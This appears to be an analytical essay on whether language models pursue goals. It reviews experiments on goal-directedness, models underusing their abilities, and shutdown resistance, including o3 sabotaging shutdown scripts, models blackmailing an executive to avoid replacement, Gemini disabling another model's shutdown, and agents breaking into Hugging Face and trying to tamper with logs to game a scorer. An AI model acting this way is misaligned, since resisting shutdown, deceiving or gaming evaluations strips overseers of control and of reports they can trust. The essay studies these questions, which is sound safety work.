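The model took the useless key more often when it gave up nothing by doing so. A weak want would explain this, because the agent collects the key only if the strength of the want (w) exceeds what it gives up (k), and k was zero on the two-path grids. A habit that competes with the pull of the goal could also explain it. The two kinds of grid differed in other ways, so the comparison isn't strong evidence for either account.

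Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and didn't consistently suppress this association when the key was irrelevant to the task. If so, the model may have made the detours without wanting keys, because it was responding to a familiar cue or half expected the key to be useful. Their prompt also explained what the symbols for keys and doors meant, which may have encouraged that expectation. A tester could replace the key with an equally useless stone. The conjecture would gain support if the detours stopped, but if they continued, the model might be drawn to any object marked on the grid.

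Some of the model's mistakes may have come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than from pursuing something other than the goal. To test this, Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to identify the contents of each square from the model's activations. The probe got about 70 percent of squares right and usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. The researchers then worked out the best moves on this decoded grid and found that, on average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. They conclude that a substantial share of the failures could reflect an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

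A wrong move can also look right on an inaccurate map by chance. If the goal lies diagonally across an open grid, two of the four possible moves are right, so almost half of all moves would look right on a map with the goal in a random place. Such matches are less likely in a dense maze, where fewer moves are right, and there the decoded maps accounted for only 37.4 percent of the mistakes. Overall, the model's moves also fit the real grid better than the decoded one, which suggests that the probe missed information the model was using. Because Arghal and colleagues decoded these maps on ordinary grids, the maps don't show whether a mistaken picture of the grid led the model to the useless keys.

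To test whether the model uses such a map to navigate, Arghal and colleagues used *patching*, in which they replaced some of its activations with those from a grid where the goal or the model was in a different place. This changed the model's choices only when they patched all layers of the network at once, either where the model processed the text of the grid or just before it answered. Patching a single layer at the places where they had read the maps had no effect. They consider these experiments preliminary and say that the causal link between the maps and the model's behavior remains an open question.

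### How much of their ability models use

The agents in the maze game made an effort that their task didn't require. A system can also make less effort than its task requires, which may indicate how strongly it pursues the outcome it was given. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues define goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use what it has, including its abilities, to achieve a given goal. They measure it by

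GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_full − R_random)

R_actual is the system's average result, R_random is the result of acting at random, and R_full is the result it would get if it used its relevant abilities fully. Suppose a system has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. If random choices give a tower of 14 centimeters, full use of its abilities would give 18, and it actually builds one of 17, its score is

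(17 − 14) / (18 − 14) = 0.75

A system with little ability can still score 1 if it does the best it can.

Finding R_full is the difficult part. In the tower task, the model wasn't given the heights of the blocks but could measure them any number of times. Each measurement had a typical error of 10 percent, and averaging four would halve that. Everitt and colleagues first asked each model only to estimate the height of a single block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers built by an agent that made errors of the same size and always chose the two blocks with the highest estimated heights.

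Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, noted that it should probably measure again, and started building anyway. Its towers were worse than it was capable of building. Everitt and colleagues found that difficulty with longer conversations didn't explain the decline.

In other tasks, the models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or build these towers while the program randomly changed some of their actions and interrupted them with excerpts from Wikipedia. Most of the models didn't use their abilities fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which is some evidence that the score measures a lasting property of a model.

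Everitt and colleagues also tested persistence more directly. A model had to build a tower of 15 blocks that collapsed when it reached a certain height, and could then rebuild it or give up. Models that scored higher on the other tasks generally rebuilt more, except for the Gemini models. But repetition can be a misleading sign of persistence, as with an agent that keeps walking into a fence. When estimating heights, weaker models sometimes got stuck measuring the same block over and over. The researchers acknowledge that the number of measurements "doesn't distinguish between habitual and deliberate behavior".

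Gemini 2.0 Flash did better on the tower task when prompted to "really go for it", and worse when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it performed far below its ability.

These results show that a model can fail to use its full ability on a task, but a low score doesn't show that the model wants nothing, because it may want something else more. Everitt and colleagues point out that companies may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish quickly, which would discourage repeated measurements. Their score covers only the goal in the prompt, so it can reveal a standing want only as a loss of effort.

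The experiments date from March and April 2025, and the models are now old. Everitt and colleagues also couldn't systematically test reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, because these often made up the results of their own actions. The findings therefore don't establish that current models fall equally short of using their full abilities.

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models in the opposite situation, where nobody assigns a goal. They adapted a game in which players choose one of six potions on each turn and try to work out its recipe. The 175 human players got no payment or course credit for learning recipes, but they gradually explored and learned to make different potions. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two other models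 behaved differently. Most either found one recipe that worked and kept using it or performed surprisingly badly, and separate runs of the same model varied little.

A model that repeatedly brews the same potion may want that potion, or it may have taken the game as a request to succeed as often as possible. The experimenters could devalue the potion by telling the model that another batch is worth nothing. If the model then switches to a new recipe, it was probably pursuing success rather than that potion.

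### Resisting shutdown

Staying switched on is useful for almost any unfinished task. If a model resists being shut down, it may have a goal of continuing to run, or it may only be trying to finish its task.

*Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* describes an experiment in which Palisade Research, an organization that studies risks from AI, gave models a series of math problems. Partway through, a message warned the models that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 initial runs. When Palisade then told the models to "allow yourself to be shut down", three of OpenAI's reasoning models still sabotaged the script in some runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time.

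Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined the same setup and concluded that the models were probably confused about which instruction took priority. Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning showed it trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. When the researchers stated clearly that complying with shutdown took priority over the problems, Gemini, o3 and o4-mini all stopped resisting. The models also complied perfectly in a version where shutdown came only after they had finished the problems.

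The table compares what each explanation predicts with what happened.

| Situation | Wants to keep running | Wants to finish the task | Misread the instructions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown interrupts the task, with no instruction to allow it | Resists | Resists | May resist | o3 resisted in 79 of 100 runs |
| The prompt clearly puts shutdown first | Resists, unless it cares more about instructions | Resists, unless it cares more about instructions | Complies | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini complied |
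| Shutdown comes after the task | Resists, unless it cares more about instructions | Complies | Complies | The models complied |

The test in the last row distinguishes a want to keep running from a want to finish the task, much like checking whether the token agent keeps gathering after its bridge is built. The result counts against a strong want to keep running but not a weak one, because the models were also following an instruction to shut down. One of the investigators accepted this in the comments on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* and said only that the experiment no longer gave him much evidence for general self-preservation.

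He also explained why a model might resist shutdown despite a seemingly plain warning. The math problems were very easy and the warning was dramatic, so Gemini often considered whether the real puzzle was getting past the shutdown. He compared this to being in an escape room and hearing a voice say that taking the key will end the game early. Many players would assume the voice was part of the game.

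Another commenter agreed that the models were pursuing their assigned task but did not find this reassuring, because most goals are easier to achieve if nobody switches the system off. A model could work this out anew in every session, whatever its current goal, and resist shutdown each time without any lasting desire to survive. The investigator replied that if people can set a model's goal in the prompt, they can also tell it that allowing shutdown comes first. He was more worried about goals that carry over from one prompt to another. This disagreement resembles the one between Christiano and Soares's defenders. It is partly about whether a general instruction would be enough or people would have to prohibit each harmful shortcut separately. Both sides expected the prompts in this experiment to generalize poorly.

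Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. The rate varied greatly between models and depended on how clearly and forcefully they were told to allow shutdown. The models were also less likely to obey this instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put standing rules, than when it came from the user.

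Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* quotes a prompt in which Palisade told models that allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Stricter prompts like this mostly reduced resistance, but Grok 4's rose from 93 to 97 percent. Ambiguity about priorities can't easily explain that increase, and we wouldn't expect a model that wants to survive to resist more after a stricter instruction. The escape-room explanation might fit, since a more emphatic warning could look even more like part of a puzzle, but someone would have to test this on Grok 4.

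*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread shutdown resistance. It accepts that some leading systems resist in some situations. But it argues that we would need much more evidence than a model that won't stop doing math problems to conclude that future systems will probably resist shutdown when resisting would lead to catastrophe.

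Other experiments are harder to explain as models pursuing an assigned task. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz put models in situations where another AI was about to be shut down. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7 percent of trials if it had a history of friendly interactions with the other model. According to one of the researchers, they didn't stress the importance of completing any task or goal in the prompts. This matters because a Google DeepMind team had found that self-protective sabotage almost disappeared when that kind of emphasis was removed from prompts.

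A want to keep running doesn't explain why a model would protect another model. Concern for a colleague might explain it, and that concern would count as a standing want under Christiano's test if the model showed it across unrelated prompts. But the experimenters supplied the friendly history, which may have encouraged the model to act like a loyal colleague. We would need to know how it behaves toward other things it has reason to value, such as a useful file that someone is about to delete.

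A commenter on the DeepMind post pointed to a similar test by Anthropic. In a simulated office, most models blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced, even though they had been given no explicit goal and the new system would pursue the same priorities. Anthropic said it couldn't tell how much of this came from a desire for self-preservation and how much from faulty reasoning about the simulated company's interests or suspicion of the setup.

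### The comparison with ape language

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) objects to inferring motives from striking cases like these. It compares research on scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and researchers took this as evidence of real language. But they hadn't worked out how often she would produce an apt combination by chance.

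Herbert Terrace had hoped to show that his chimpanzee Nim could use language, but when he recorded and counted Nim's signs, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs asking repeatedly for an orange, with almost no grammar. Nobody had reason to doubt that Nim wanted the orange, but the researchers had mistaken persistent requests for linguistic skill. An AI researcher might make the opposite mistake and take a skill at following prompts for a want.

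Summerfield and colleagues cite the case in which GPT-4 supposedly decided to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and lied to him about being blind. People often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and used the website on the model's behalf. Summerfield and colleagues make a similar complaint about the blackmail study, whose scenario excluded other ways of achieving the goal and put the model under strong pressure.

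Their main proposal is to compare alarming scenarios with harmless ones. Suppose a model is told to recommend one dessert but also learns that another is better. If its choices are as inconsistent as other models' choices between finishing a task and shutting down, the shutdown experiments may show only that models handle conflicting instructions inconsistently. If its choices are much more consistent, something about shutdown itself may matter. Arghal and colleagues used this kind of control when they compared grids with and without a useless key.

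Palisade's 100,000 trials address the complaint about anecdotes because they show how often resistance occurs and which instructions change it. They don't by themselves address the complaint about controls. The DeepMind team's version comes closer because it keeps the shutdown but schedules it after the task, so it no longer conflicts with finishing the task.

Summerfield and colleagues also question the evidence from written reasoning. Researchers disagree about whether this text reflects the process that produces a model's answer, and it often omits a hint that demonstrably changed the answer. If a sentence about survival doesn't prove that a model wants to survive, a sentence about solving a puzzle doesn't prove that it thinks it is solving one. The change in Gemini's behavior after the DeepMind team clarified the prompt is stronger evidence than its explanations.

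They also compare a language model to an actor who can convincingly play a gangster without having a gangster's desires. The actor's conduct on stage doesn't predict what he will do at home. But if a model behaved like a gangster under every prompt, the comparison would no longer help, because there would be no offstage behavior to contrast with the performance. The objection is therefore strongest against conclusions drawn from a single scenario, and many of the most widely reported examples come from single scenarios.

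### Soares's prediction now

Soares argued in 2023 that as AI systems got better at long tasks, they would also want things more, in the sense that they would keep pursuing an outcome despite obstacles. Systems can now complete much longer tasks. In May 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. METR considers its estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length.

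One example of persistence is from July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that they mainly aimed to learn how the test's scorer worked. As evidence, Greenblatt's summary of the same title (2026) reports that the agents found a universal cheat within four hours, then worked for days to make the scorer accept it, including by trying to tamper with logs.

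These agents kept returning to one target despite obstacles, as Soares predicted. Their target also fits his second claim, that a system may pursue something other than what its designers intended. A high score could be the reward, or the stand-in for reward, that Christiano thought such systems might come to want. But the agents were taking a test with a scorer, so their behavior doesn't show whether they would have looked for a scorer during a task without one.

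Long tasks may require less of this persistence than Soares thought. METR's time horizon measures how long a task a system can complete, not how often it had to recover from setbacks. The models Everitt and colleagues tested often cut corners on tasks with only a few blocks, but they were much less capable than Mythos. Repeating the block experiments with current models would show whether systems that can work for many hours also use more of their ability on small tasks.

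The evidence for wants that last from one task to another is weaker. Clearer instructions removed shutdown resistance in several models, and GPT-OSS-20B took only occasional detours for a useless key. The friendly-model experiment and Grok 4's response to stricter prompts are harder to explain without such wants, but both need better controls. One commenter on the DeepMind post expected models to reason more about staying on, gaining resources and other steps that help with many goals as companies trained them on longer tasks. He thought current models didn't yet reason this way enough to make their resistance hard to remove.

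To check that expectation, researchers could run the test with many unrelated tasks on models of different ability, clearly instructing them to allow shutdown and leave unneeded resources alone. If models that can complete longer tasks disobey more often, and always to bring about the same few outcomes, Soares's argument would apply to standing wants as well as to persistence within a task. If they only get better at completing whatever task the prompt sets, Christiano was right to separate the two.
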